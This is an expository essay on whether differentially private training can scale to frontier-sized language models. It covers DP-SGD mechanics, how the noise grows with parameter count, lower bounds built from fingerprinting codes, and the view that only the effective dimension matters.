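# Whether noise-based guarantees such as differential privacy can scale to frontier-sized models

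## What a noise-based guarantee is, and where model size enters it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data about people. It "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset" (NIST, 2025). Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and it has become the usual way to prove a limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. The US government applied it to its 2020 census release, and Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn have also adopted it.

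Trained models need such a limit because they can memorise their training data. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) describes how Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, trained a chatbot on people's private messages. The company had tried to remove identifying details, but the chatbot still repeated memorised conversations to strangers. The standard defence is to limit how much each training example can influence the model and to add random noise to every parameter at every update. The total noise therefore grows with the number of parameters, and researchers disagree about whether the method can scale to frontier-sized models, those with parameter counts and training compute near the largest in use. When McKenna, Huang and colleagues wrote *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the largest models trained this way had hundreds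 of millions of parameters. Google has since pretrained VaultGemma, which has one billion.

### The definition

Suppose a company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000. It then hires Rick and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now compute Rick's salary as 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Fioretto and colleagues use this example to show that two exact answers, each harmless alone, can together expose one person. If the company had added random noise to each average, the change could have come from Rick's salary or from the noise, so the subtraction would reveal little about what he earns.

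Differential privacy makes this idea exact. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a language model, M is the whole training run and the outcome is the finished set of weights. ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.1 lets the probability of any outcome change by about 10% when one record is added or removed. An ε of 1 lets it change by a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. Whoever applies the guarantee must separately choose what counts as a record, such as a text sequence, a document, or everything one person wrote.

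Someone who examines the model can learn almost nothing about a person beyond what they could have learned if that person's record had been left out of the data. The guarantee doesn't cover what can be inferred about a person from other people's records. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of Rick, a smoker in an early study of smoking and cancer. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer raises his premium. This harms Rick, but the study would have reached the same finding without him, so differential privacy does not count it as a breach. Within its scope, the protection is unusually strong because it holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the algorithm and any amount of outside information.

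The second number, δ, is roughly the allowed probability that the bound fails. It has to be very small because the definition permits an algorithm that publishes each record outright with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. On a dataset of n records, that algorithm would expose δn people on average. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/n, as recommended in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide to private training (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023).

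The guarantee needs a δ when the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) because the privacy loss then has no upper limit. Privacy loss, the natural measure of leakage, is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability with the record and its probability without it. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that if one record can shift an answer by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation s, the privacy loss also follows a bell curve, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where ρ is at most Δ²/(2s²). No finite ε covers every possible loss on that curve, so δ allows for the very rare large ones.

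When the answer is a list of d numbers instead of one, Δ in the formula for Gaussian noise becomes the Euclidean length of the largest shift that one record can cause. The formula does not include d, which matters for large models. Laplace noise, the older alternative, depends on the sum of the absolute shifts across all coordinates. That sum can be √d times the Euclidean length, so at a billion parameters Laplace noise might have to be about 32,000 times larger in every coordinate.

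### One step of private training

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, and each number shows how the model's error would change if that parameter moved slightly. The algorithm then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.

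*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explains why training a neural network normally and then adding noise to its weights fails. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can change the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst imaginable case would destroy the model. The paper instead controls each example's influence during training, building on earlier work with simpler models. The resulting algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), remains the standard.

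1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records enters independently with probability q = B/N, so the batch holds B records on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, and add to each of the d coordinates an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σC.
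5. Divide by B and update the parameters with the result.

Here σ is the noise multiplier, the size of the noise relative to the clipping length C. After clipping, adding or removing one record can move the sum by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C, so the datasets with and without that record yield similar distributions of updates. This bound requires clipping each example's gradient before summing. Developers of ordinary models also clip gradients, but usually after averaging, which doesn't limit any individual example's contribution.

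Clipping distorts the average gradient, since it shrinks the few largest gradients more than the rest. A high threshold C avoids the distortion but adds more noise, because the noise scales with C. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning language models worked best with a threshold so low that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training. Clipping also requires a separate gradient for each record, which slows training and uses memory, although better software has reduced this overhead considerably.

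### From one step to a whole run

A training run repeats this step thousands of times on the same data. Three properties of differential privacy turn a guarantee for one step into a guarantee for the finished model.

Post-processing is the simplest of them. Once an algorithm has produced a private output, no further computation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. This follows from the definition. For any function g, g(M(D)) falls in a set S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that g maps into S, and the definition already bounds that probability. So a company can compress a privately trained model, publish it, or let users query it a billion times without changing ε. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) adapts the recent optimiser Muon to private training. The private version has the same privacy analysis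 as DP-SGD, again by post-processing, because its momentum and matrix operations only process gradients that already carry noise.

Composition describes how privacy loss accumulates when data are used repeatedly. If k algorithms are each ε-private, publishing all their outputs is kε-private, because the probability ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Over a run of 10,000 steps, this sum would be far too large to be useful. Steinke shows that the sum cannot be improved for δ = 0, but also that the worst case is unlikely. In an example with k noisy answers, it requires all k noise draws to fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Allowing a small δ to cover such events makes the total grow much more slowly. With Gaussian noise, the total privacy loss over k steps follows a normal distribution with mean kρ and standard deviation √(2kρ). As long as kρ is below 2, the standard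 deviation exceeds the mean, so the budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss further, because an observer who does not know which records entered a batch learns less about any one of them. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018) gave a general analysis of this effect in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. If a step is ε-private for the records in its batch, and each record enters with probability q, then the step's ε for the whole dataset is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is close to qε when ε is small. At a sampling rate of 1%, an ε of 0.5 drops to about 0.0065, but an ε of 5 drops only to about 0.9, so sampling helps much less when the noise is weak.

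Software called a privacy accountant combines these effects, and better accounting has given much smaller values of ε for the same training run. Abadi and colleagues considered a run of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier composition theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their method, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss more closely, gave 1.26. Later accountants are tighter still. For a million records, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1, Ponomareva and colleagues report ε = 0.59 after one pass over the data and 4.62 after a hundred passes, at δ = 10⁻⁶.

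However, the sampling must actually be random. Most training pipelines instead shuffle the data and read it in order, which is easier when the dataset is too large for memory. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) warn in *JAX-Privacy*, which describes Google's library for private training, that this shortcut barely affects accuracy but invalidates a guarantee the accountant computed for random sampling. Such errors are hard to notice because a model with too little protection trains smoothly and scores well.

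### Where the number of parameters enters

The privacy accountant computes ε from the sampling rate, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and δ. It does not use the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand parameters and one with a trillion get the same ε from the same settings. In this narrow sense the guarantee scales to any size, though size does affect how useful the model is.

Each coordinate of the averaged gradient receives noise with standard deviation σC/B. With C = 1 this is σ/B, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues call the noise-batch ratio. The d draws are independent, so their squares add, and the length of the whole noise vector is close to

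σ × C × √d / B.

The averaged gradient, by contrast, can never be longer than C, whatever the size of the model. Take a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1:

| Trainable parameters | Noise length at a batch of 1,000 | Batch that brings the length to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | about 32 | about 32,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a million parameters, the noise is as long as the longest possible gradient. With a trillion, it is at least a thousand times longer than the gradient, and only a batch of a million records would let the gradient match it again. Li, Tramèr and colleagues note that many researchers blamed this growth in noise for the poor results of early private language models.

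The last column needs a qualification, because it holds the noise multiplier at 1. On a fixed dataset, a larger batch raises the sampling rate, which weakens the amplification, and the same ε then requires a larger multiplier. Gaponov and colleagues give the noise that a fixed budget requires. Up to a constant, the standard deviation per coordinate of the averaged gradient, with C = 1, is √(K log(1/δ)) / (nε) for K steps on n records. Multiplied by √d, this gives a total length of about

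√(d × K × log(1/δ)) / (nε).

The batch size no longer appears in the formula. Where the formula holds, only more records, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee can offset a larger d. With the steps and guarantee fixed, a model with a million times more parameters needs a thousand times more records to keep the same noise length.

Real training departs somewhat from the formula. With small batches, the multiplier falls so low that amplification works badly. This is why Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that larger batches, up to a threshold, improved the ratio of gradient to noise even at a fixed number of steps. If the number of passes over the data is fixed instead, larger batches also reduce the noise by requiring fewer steps. In experiments by Gaponov and colleagues, which included a language model of 30 million parameters, the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without.

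### Why a long noise vector need not ruin training

The length of the noise vector alone is a poor measure of how much the noise harms training, because the noise spreads evenly over all directions and the gradient may not. In the trillion-parameter case with a batch of 1,000, the noise vector has a length of 1,000, but its standard deviation along any single direction chosen in advance is only 0.001. If the useful part of the gradient lies in 100 such directions, the noise within them has a length of about 0.001 × √100 = 0.01, while the gradient can be as long as 1.

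Elsewhere, the effect of the noise depends on the shape of the loss. Random noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill, so its first-order effect averages to zero. The remaining effect comes from curvature. For a learning rate η and noise of standard deviation s per coordinate, one step raises the expected loss by about ½η²s² times the sum of the loss's curvatures over all d directions. If the loss curves equally in every direction, that sum is proportional to d, and noise in every direction adds to the loss. If the loss curves in a hundred directions and is flat in the others, only those hundred contribute to the sum, and the rest of the noise moves parameters without affecting the model's predictions.

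This argument applies only near the current weights. A direction that is flat there may not stay flat after thousands of noisy steps have moved the weights far along it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, ran into the same problem in their proofs. The accumulated noise leaves the weights at a distance of order √d from the best solution, so even a tiny gradient in the neglected directions can add up to a large error. They could remove the dependence on d only by assuming that the gradient falls off quickly enough outside its main directions.

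There is evidence that such conditions can occur in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the gradient during language model fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). Li, Tramèr and colleagues privately fine-tuned models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters and found that the larger ones did better, the opposite of what one would expect from the √d calculation. Both studies used models that had already learned language from public text without noise, so they don't test whether a model can learn everything from noisy gradients. In that case, the useful directions may be more numerous and may change during training.

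DP-SGD ignores this structure and adds the same noise in every direction. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) is motivated by the possibility that an algorithm could identify the few important directions and discard the rest, so that the noise would depend only on the number kept. But the gradients that reveal those directions come from the private data, so finding them also requires noise and uses part of the privacy budget.

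### Five views

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these facts. The most pessimistic view is that dimension is a real barrier, because for some learning problems every private algorithm provably has an error that grows with d. Others hold that only the effective dimension counts, meaning the number of directions in which gradients are large enough to matter, and that this may be tiny even in a huge model. A more practical view is that developers can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by pretraining on public data, to which the guarantee does not apply, and then fine-tuning on private data, perhaps updating only a small set of parameters. According to the scaling view, noise shrinks relative to the gradient as datasets and batches grow, so enough data and compute can overcome it at any model size. The last approach leaves the weights unprotected and adds the noise to the model's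 outputs, where the number of parameters does not matter.

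## The view that dimension is a real barrier

The case for a barrier rests on proofs that cover every private algorithm, so no better optimiser or privacy accountant could remove the error that extra parameters add. The proofs concern convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global one, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but theorists study convex ones because they can work out almost exactly how well the best private algorithm does on them.

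### The lowest error a private algorithm can reach

Suppose a developer has n records and wants to find the d parameters that minimise the average loss over them. The parameters must lie in a bounded convex set of diameter B, the largest distance between any two of its points. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that one record's loss can change per unit of distance. Even a point picked from the set without looking at the data therefore has an excess risk, meaning average loss above the minimum, of at most B × L.

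Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited*, gave private algorithms for this problem and lower bounds that nearly match them. With later refinements, the lowest excess risk that a private algorithm can guarantee across all such problems is, up to constants and small logarithmic factors,

- BL × d / (nε) under pure DP, where δ is zero;
- BL × √(d log(1/δ)) / (nε) under approximate DP, where δ is small but positive.

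When a formula gives a value above BL, the error is of order BL, and a private algorithm can't guarantee much better accuracy than a blind guess.

The algorithm behind the approximate-DP rate is closely related to DP-SGD. In each of n² steps, it picks one random record, adds Gaussian noise to that record's gradient and updates the parameters. So the method developers already use has the best possible dependence on d for this class of problems. For pure DP, Bassily and colleagues instead sampled the parameters with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises.

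The number of records needed for the same error grows with √d under approximate DP, as the length of the noise vector does, and with d under pure DP. If every record's loss also curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction (strong convexity), the approximate-DP rate improves to about d / (n²ε²), which still grows with d.

These rates measure the loss on the training data. New data from the same source adds an error of about BL/√n, which is present even without privacy, as Bombari and Mondelli (2024) recount in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*. The error due to privacy is the larger of the two roughly when d log(1/δ) exceeds nε². Large models usually have far more parameters than a fine-tuning dataset has records, so they are well past that point.

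### How an accurate average exposes the people in it

The lower bounds come from a simpler task, computing averages. Suppose a dataset records d yes-or-no attributes, coded +1 and −1, for each of n people, and someone publishes the average of every attribute with a random error of about 1/3. To find out whether Alice is in the dataset, an attacker who knows her attributes multiplies each published average by her value for that attribute and adds up the results.

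If Alice is one of the n people in the data, her record adds 1/n to each of the d terms, or d/n in total. If she isn't, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of around √d/3. With 1,000 people and 100 million attributes, Alice's contribution is 100,000 and the random part is about 3,300. A shift of 1/1,000 in a single attribute is too small to detect under an error of 1/3, but the sum of 100 million such shifts reveals that she is in the data.

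This attack works against one way of adding noise, but a lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm. If the attributes were fair coin flips, an algorithm could answer "zero" everywhere without looking at the data and still be close. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved a bound that covers every algorithm, using a tool from copyright protection. A publisher hides a different string of d bits, a codeword, in each customer's copy of a film or program. Customers who collude can compare copies and tamper with the bits that differ, but they can't detect a bit on which all their copies agree. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords with a tracing procedure that lets the publisher identify at least one colluder from the pirated copy while almost never accusing an innocent customer. Gábor Tardos showed that codewords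 of about n² bits are enough for n customers.

The proof turns this code against the private algorithm:

1. Take the n codewords as the dataset, one per record.
2. Ask the private algorithm for the fraction of ones in each of the d columns, with an error of at most 1/3, and round each answer to 0 or 1.
3. Where every record has a 1, the true fraction is 1, so the answer is at least 2/3 and rounds to 1. The same holds for columns of zeros. The rounded answers therefore agree with the records wherever the records agree with each other, exactly as a pirated copy would.
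4. Run the tracing procedure on the rounded answers. It almost always identifies someone in the dataset, so at least one record comes up with a probability of about 1/n or more.
5. Delete that record and run everything again. Privacy allows the probability to fall only by a factor of e^ε and a further δ, so if δ is far below 1/n, the procedure still identifies the deleted record with a probability of order 1/n. But that record is now innocent, and the code makes a false identification much rarer than that.

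The contradiction means that a private algorithm needs at least about √d records to be this accurate. Without privacy, a number of records proportional to log d is enough to estimate the averages of the population the data came from. For a billion attributes, √d is about 32,000 and log d is about 21.

The factors of ε and δ come from copying records. If each codeword is repeated k times, changing one codeword changes k records, which weakens an ε guarantee to kε. With k = 1/ε copies, the guarantee is about 1, so the argument above applies to the n/k distinct codewords, and the required n rises to √d/ε. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) uses more copies. At ε = 1, a group of k records has a privacy parameter of k, so the code's false identifications must be rarer than about e^(−k). That requires codewords of length d ≈ (n/k)² × k, which rearranges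 to n ≈ √(dk). Since k can rise to around log(1/δ) before the δ term becomes too large, the rate gains a factor of √log(1/δ).

The argument also works without an artificial dataset such as a codebook. *The Cost of Privacy* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2019) uses the same kind of tracing attack to prove lower bounds for estimating averages and for linear regression when the data are drawn at random from well-behaved distributions.

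### From averages to training

Bassily and colleagues turned the result about averages into a result about training with a very simple loss. Each record z is a list of d numbers, each either +1/√d or −1/√d. The loss is −⟨θ, z⟩, the negative inner product of the parameters θ and the record, and θ must stay inside a ball of radius 1. The θ that minimizes the average loss then points in the same direction as the average of the records.

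If the trained parameters θ have a low loss, they must point in nearly the same direction as the average of the training data, so anyone who sees them can estimate that average well. The training set acts as the fingerprinting code and the trained model as the pirated copy. In the hard dataset, the average has a length of about √d/(nε), and a private θ stays a constant distance from the average's direction. The excess risk is at least the average's length times half the square of that distance, so it is also of order √d/(nε).

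Replacing differential privacy with a weaker form of protection may not remove the barrier. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) constructs convex problems in which any learner that beats the best private error by more than a logarithmic factor is traceable, meaning that an attacker who sees the output can recognise about 1/α² of the training records, where α is the learner's error. Learning these problems to that error takes about the same number of records, so a learner that uses no more data than it needs exposes a constant fraction of it.

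For these problems, there is hardly any middle ground between private and traceable. This does not hold for all learning problems. The same paper shows that some classification problems, such as finding the threshold that separates two classes of numbers, have no differentially private solution, yet a learner can solve them while exposing only a small fraction of its data.

### Problems without a bounded set

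The linear loss works only inside a bounded set, since otherwise θ could grow without limit and the loss would fall to minus infinity. Neural network training usually has no such boundary. This matters because researchers have found unbounded problems in which the error depends on the rank of the data (the number of independent directions the records span) rather than on d.

Liu and Lu (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM*, showed that removing the boundary does not help in general. They extend the loss beyond the set K by defining, for every θ,

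ℓ̃(θ; z) = min over y in K of [ ℓ(y; z) + L‖θ − y‖ ].

The extended loss equals the original loss inside K. Outside K, it adds a penalty for distance from K, and the function remains convex with the same Lipschitz constant. Moving an answer from outside K to the nearest point of K never raises the loss, and it preserves the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. If a private algorithm did well on the extended problem, moving its answers into K in this way would therefore give a private algorithm that beats the lower bound on the original, bounded problem, which is impossible.

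Liu and Lu also proved the full rate, including the √log(1/δ) factor, for ‖θ − z‖₁, a loss that needs no extension. This loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters and the record. Its gradient has an entry of +1 or −1 in nearly every coordinate, and the signs change as θ moves past the data. The gradients are therefore not confined to a few fixed directions, as they are in problems with dimension-free rates, and most of the noise falls in directions that affect the loss.

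### The cost in running time

All these results limit accuracy, however long the algorithm runs. Menart and Nikolov (2025), in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, asked how much computation a private algorithm needs, measured by the number of single-record gradients it computes.

Their main result covers algorithms that access the data only through a private oracle. In each round, the optimiser chooses a batch of records and the points at which to evaluate their gradients. The oracle computes the true gradients and returns a private message about them. The message can take any form that meets a privacy condition with parameter ρ, from the privacy-loss curve described earlier. Gaussian noise satisfies this condition. DP-SGD fits this description because its message is the noisy sum of clipped gradients.

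For convex losses whose gradients may jump, and for d of at least about 1/α², DP-SGD with batches of m records needs on the order of

(√d + d/m) / α²

gradients to reach an excess risk of α, with BL set to 1 and ρ treated as a constant. An algorithm without privacy needs about 1/α². (With extremely small batches or very low errors another limit, dm/log(1/α), can be smaller and then applies instead.)

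The proof uses a loss with about 1/α² hidden random directions, and the optimiser has to learn roughly d units of information about each. If the gradient that reveals a direction appears c times in a batch, a private message can leak at most c²ρ units about that direction. Because this bound grows with the square of c, it is efficient to collect many copies in one batch. Learning one direction then takes √(d/ρ) copies, and learning all 1/α² directions takes √d/(α²√ρ). When the batch is smaller than √d, the copies have to be spread over many batches, where the same number of copies leaks less information, and this produces the d/m term.

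With a billion parameters and a batch of 1,000, the ratio of parameters to batch size (d/m) is a million, so the run needs around 30 times more gradients than with very large batches. Without privacy, batches above a constant size only waste gradients on such problems. The bound gives a theoretical reason for the very large batches that practitioners of private training were already using.

Algorithms that make better use of the private oracle than DP-SGD does might do better, since the proof covers them only when they use up to about d/log(1/α) gradients. Menart and Nikolov also show that well-tuned DP-SGD matches the bound when d exceeds roughly 1/α⁴.

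Smooth losses, whose gradients change gradually, require much less computation. The analysis for this case drops the oracle and assumes only that the final output is private. The requirement is then about √d/(α√log(1/δ)), plus the smaller of 1/α² and n, and a known type of algorithm nearly achieves it. This requirement does not depend on ε. Lowering ε to make the guarantee stricter raises the lowest error that an algorithm can reach, but reaching any error above that level takes no longer.

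### Two worked cases

The table applies the approximate-DP formula to realistic numbers, ignoring constants and measuring error in units of BL. One case is a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples. Another is a trillion-parameter model pretrained on the data Google used for VaultGemma. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), that dataset has 13 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 12.7 billion records. The last column gives the figures for VaultGemma itself.

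| | Fine-tuning | Pretraining at a trillion parameters | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters, d | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| Records, n | 100,000 | 12.7 billion | 12.7 billion |
| ε | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| δ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| √(d log(1/δ)) | 118,000 | 4.8 million | 152,000 |
| nε | 300,000 | 25.4 billion | 25.4 billion |
| Error rate | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.000006 |

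An error of 0.4 is close to useless, since a blind guess has an error of at most 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 4 million examples. In the pretraining case, the thousandfold increase in parameters multiplies the error by only about 32, while the dataset is 127,000 times larger. For VaultGemma, the privacy term is a little below the sampling error of 1/√n, which is about 0.000009. Pure DP would be useless in both main cases, because d/(nε) is more than 3,000 for fine-tuning and about 39 for pretraining.

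The settings do not quite meet the conditions of the theorems. Liu and Lu assume that ε is at most 1, and Bassily and colleagues assume that it is below some constant. Both papers also assume that δ is well below 1/n, but VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/n. Lowering δ to 10⁻¹² would meet the condition on δ and raise the error rate by only about a tenth.

### Why practice runs the other way

Results in practice look like the reverse of the table. Private fine-tuning works well, and larger models did better at it in experiments by Li, Tramèr and colleagues. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) also reports that larger models lost less accuracy to privacy, a finding it calls "quite surprising". Most of that paper's experiments trained small sets of added parameters, so d was far below the size of the model, but Li, Tramèr and colleagues got good results by fine-tuning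 whole models.

Privately pretrained models still perform worse than non-private ones, even though the formula gives a tiny error for private pretraining. VaultGemma correctly answers 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size answers 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text written by the same two models, and on science topics VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

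Part of the puzzle arises because the two numbers are different kinds of bounds. The 0.4 for fine-tuning is a lower bound, meaning that there is a convex problem of that size on which no private algorithm can get the error below 0.4. Fine-tuning a language model may be much easier, possibly because its gradients lie mostly in a few directions, which is the subject of the next view. The 0.0002 for pretraining is useful only as an upper bound, an error that some algorithm can reach if the loss is convex and the algorithm has enough time to run. The loss in neural network pretraining is not convex, and pretraining may not allow enough time.

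These error rates are in units of BL, and B and L probably differ enormously between fine-tuning and pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from a good model and moves the weights a short way, so the relevant B is small. If BL were 0.1, an error rate of 0.4 would add only 0.04 to the loss. Pretraining starts from random weights and moves them much further. If BL were 10,000, an error rate of 0.0002 would add 2 to the loss. That would be a severe handicap, since a model that guesses uniformly among VaultGemma's 256,000 tokens has a loss of only about 12.5.

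These values of BL are only illustrations, because nobody has a reliable figure for a large language model. But Bombari and Mondelli calculated the corresponding product for a simple network in which only the last layer is trained, and found that it grows in proportion to the number of records. More data then increases the supposed constant as fast as it reduces d/(nε) or √d/(nε), so the standard upper bounds are not informative for that model.

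Non-convexity affects pretraining more than fine-tuning. In a convex problem, a noisy run still moves towards the best region, though noise limits how close it gets. In a non-convex problem, noise early in training could send the run permanently into a worse region. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already passed that stage without noise, which is an argument for pretraining on public data.

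Running time may matter as much as data. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each, which is 52 billion gradients, or roughly four passes over the data. For that many gradients, Menart and Nikolov's formula for DP-SGD gives the lowest error the run could guarantee on the hardest non-smooth convex problems. It is about 0.0008 for a billion parameters, more than a hundred times the error the data would allow, and about 0.0075 for a trillion. Lowering that to 0.0002 with the same batch size would take about 70 trillion gradients, or nearly 6,000 passes over the data.

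By this calculation, a pretraining run ends long before it has learned all it could from its data. But this depends heavily on the type of loss. If the loss were smooth and convex, an algorithm other than DP-SGD could reach about 0.0002 in about two passes. It is unclear which case a language model resembles more, so slow convergence is a plausible but unestablished explanation for VaultGemma's gap.

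### What the bounds imply for neural networks

Convex problems are a special case of the problems that a general-purpose training algorithm might face, so the worst case for such an algorithm is at least as bad as the convex worst case. No private algorithm can therefore guarantee an error independent of d for every loss and every dataset. Better optimisers and tighter accounting can improve the constants, but overcoming the √d factor requires special structure in the problem, public data (which has lower bounds of its own), or a number of records that grows with the model.

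The bounds don't show that any particular network must incur this much error. A single hard loss is enough to prove a lower bound for a whole class, and the bound need not hold even for other simple losses. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) points out that the 2014 results do not apply to linear regression with no assumptions about how the data arose, because Bassily and colleagues proved them for the linear loss and for the squared distance between θ and a record. Linear regression needed a separate proof, which came twelve years later. Nobody has a comparable proof for training a transformer on text.

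There are also models with a huge number of parameters for which the barrier provably does not appear. Bombari and Mondelli studied the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values while the second layer learns. They let the number of parameters grow without limit, starting from about the square of the number of records. The privacy cost did not grow with it. With input dimension k, the difference in test error between private and ordinary training is at most about

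k/(nε) + √(k/n) + √(n/k^1.5),

which becomes small when n is well above k and well below k^1.5. In this range about k records are enough to learn what the model can learn, and the others serve to drown out the noise. What counts is the difficulty of the task relative to the amount of data, and extra parameters do no harm.

The same paper reports a similar pattern in a small network that was trained fully. On 50,000 images of handwritten digits, the accuracy of private training rose until the network had about 100,000 parameters and then stayed level up to about 10 million. Both the theorem and the experiment concern tasks with a large surplus of data. Language modelling may not have such a surplus, since non-private models keep improving as their datasets grow.

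The fine-tuning results also may not hold for larger models. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* raises the possibility, in a footnote, that the models it calls large were still too small for the disadvantages of size to outweigh the benefits. The lower bounds can't settle this, because they don't give a size at which a particular network would start to perform worse.

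## The view that only the effective dimension counts

The lower bounds come from problems in which almost every direction matters. Each column of a fingerprinting code carries separate information, so noise in any column does damage. In real training problems, gradients may be large in only a few directions. If the number of these directions, the effective dimension, stays small as models grow, ordinary DP-SGD can work at any size.

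### Generalised linear models

The clearest proofs are for generalised linear models. These models use a record's features x only through the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩, which multiplies each feature by its own parameter and adds the results. Examples include linear regression, logistic regression, and a neural network with one output in which only the last layer is trained.

Jain and Thakurta (2014) analysed a simple algorithm for such models in *(Near) Dimension Independent Risk Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*. The algorithm trains without noise, using a penalty on large parameters to limit how far one record can move the solution, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every parameter. The prediction for a record changes by the inner product of the noise and x. The terms of that sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical change is about s times the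 length of x, however many parameters there are.

Earlier analyses of the same algorithm gave error bounds that grew with d or √d. Jain and Thakurta's bound is roughly proportional to √log(1/δ)/(ε√n) and does not depend on d.

Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved a sharper result for gradient descent with noise at every step. In a generalised linear model, the gradient for a record is its feature vector multiplied by a number. All the gradients therefore lie in the space that the feature vectors span, and the dimension of that space is the rank r of the data. The proof ignores how far the parameters drift outside this space, because that drift doesn't change the loss. Inside it, noise of standard deviation s per coordinate has a squared length of rs² on average, not ds². The excess risk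 is then at most about

L‖θ*‖ × √(r log(1/δ)) / (nε),

where θ* is the best parameter vector. This is the rate from the barrier view with r in place of d.

The rank can never exceed the number of records, so the error bound is much smaller when there are far fewer records than parameters. For a billion parameters, 100,000 examples, ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the √d formula gave an error of 0.4. For a generalised linear model of the same size, the error is at most about 0.004 in units of L‖θ*‖, or about 0.0001 if the features span only 100 directions.

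Song and colleagues also proved that no private algorithm can do better than √r, apart from the logarithmic factor. Their hard dataset again contains a fingerprinting code, this time in the labels. Each record's features pick out at most one coordinate, its label is a bit of the code, and the loss is the absolute difference between ⟨θ, x⟩ and the label. The barrier therefore still applies whenever the data span many directions.

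These bounds assume a known limit on gradient length. Developers of neural networks don't have one, so they clip gradients to a chosen maximum length. Song and colleagues showed that clipping preserves the √r dependence for generalised linear models, where training on clipped gradients minimises a slightly different convex loss. But if the clipping threshold is far below the gradients' unclipped length, the minimum of that loss can be far from the minimum of the original loss.

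### Why a boundary brings the parameter count back

The linear loss in Bassily and colleagues' lower bound also depends on θ only through an inner product, and n records span at most n directions. Yet the error keeps growing with √d well after d exceeds n, because θ must stay inside a ball.

Suppose the useful part of θ has length 1 and training has added noise of length 30 in directions that no record uses. If θ is unconstrained, this noise doesn't affect the loss, because its inner product with every record is zero. If θ has to fit inside a ball of radius 1, the algorithm must shrink the whole vector about thirtyfold, which reduces the useful part to a length of about 0.03.

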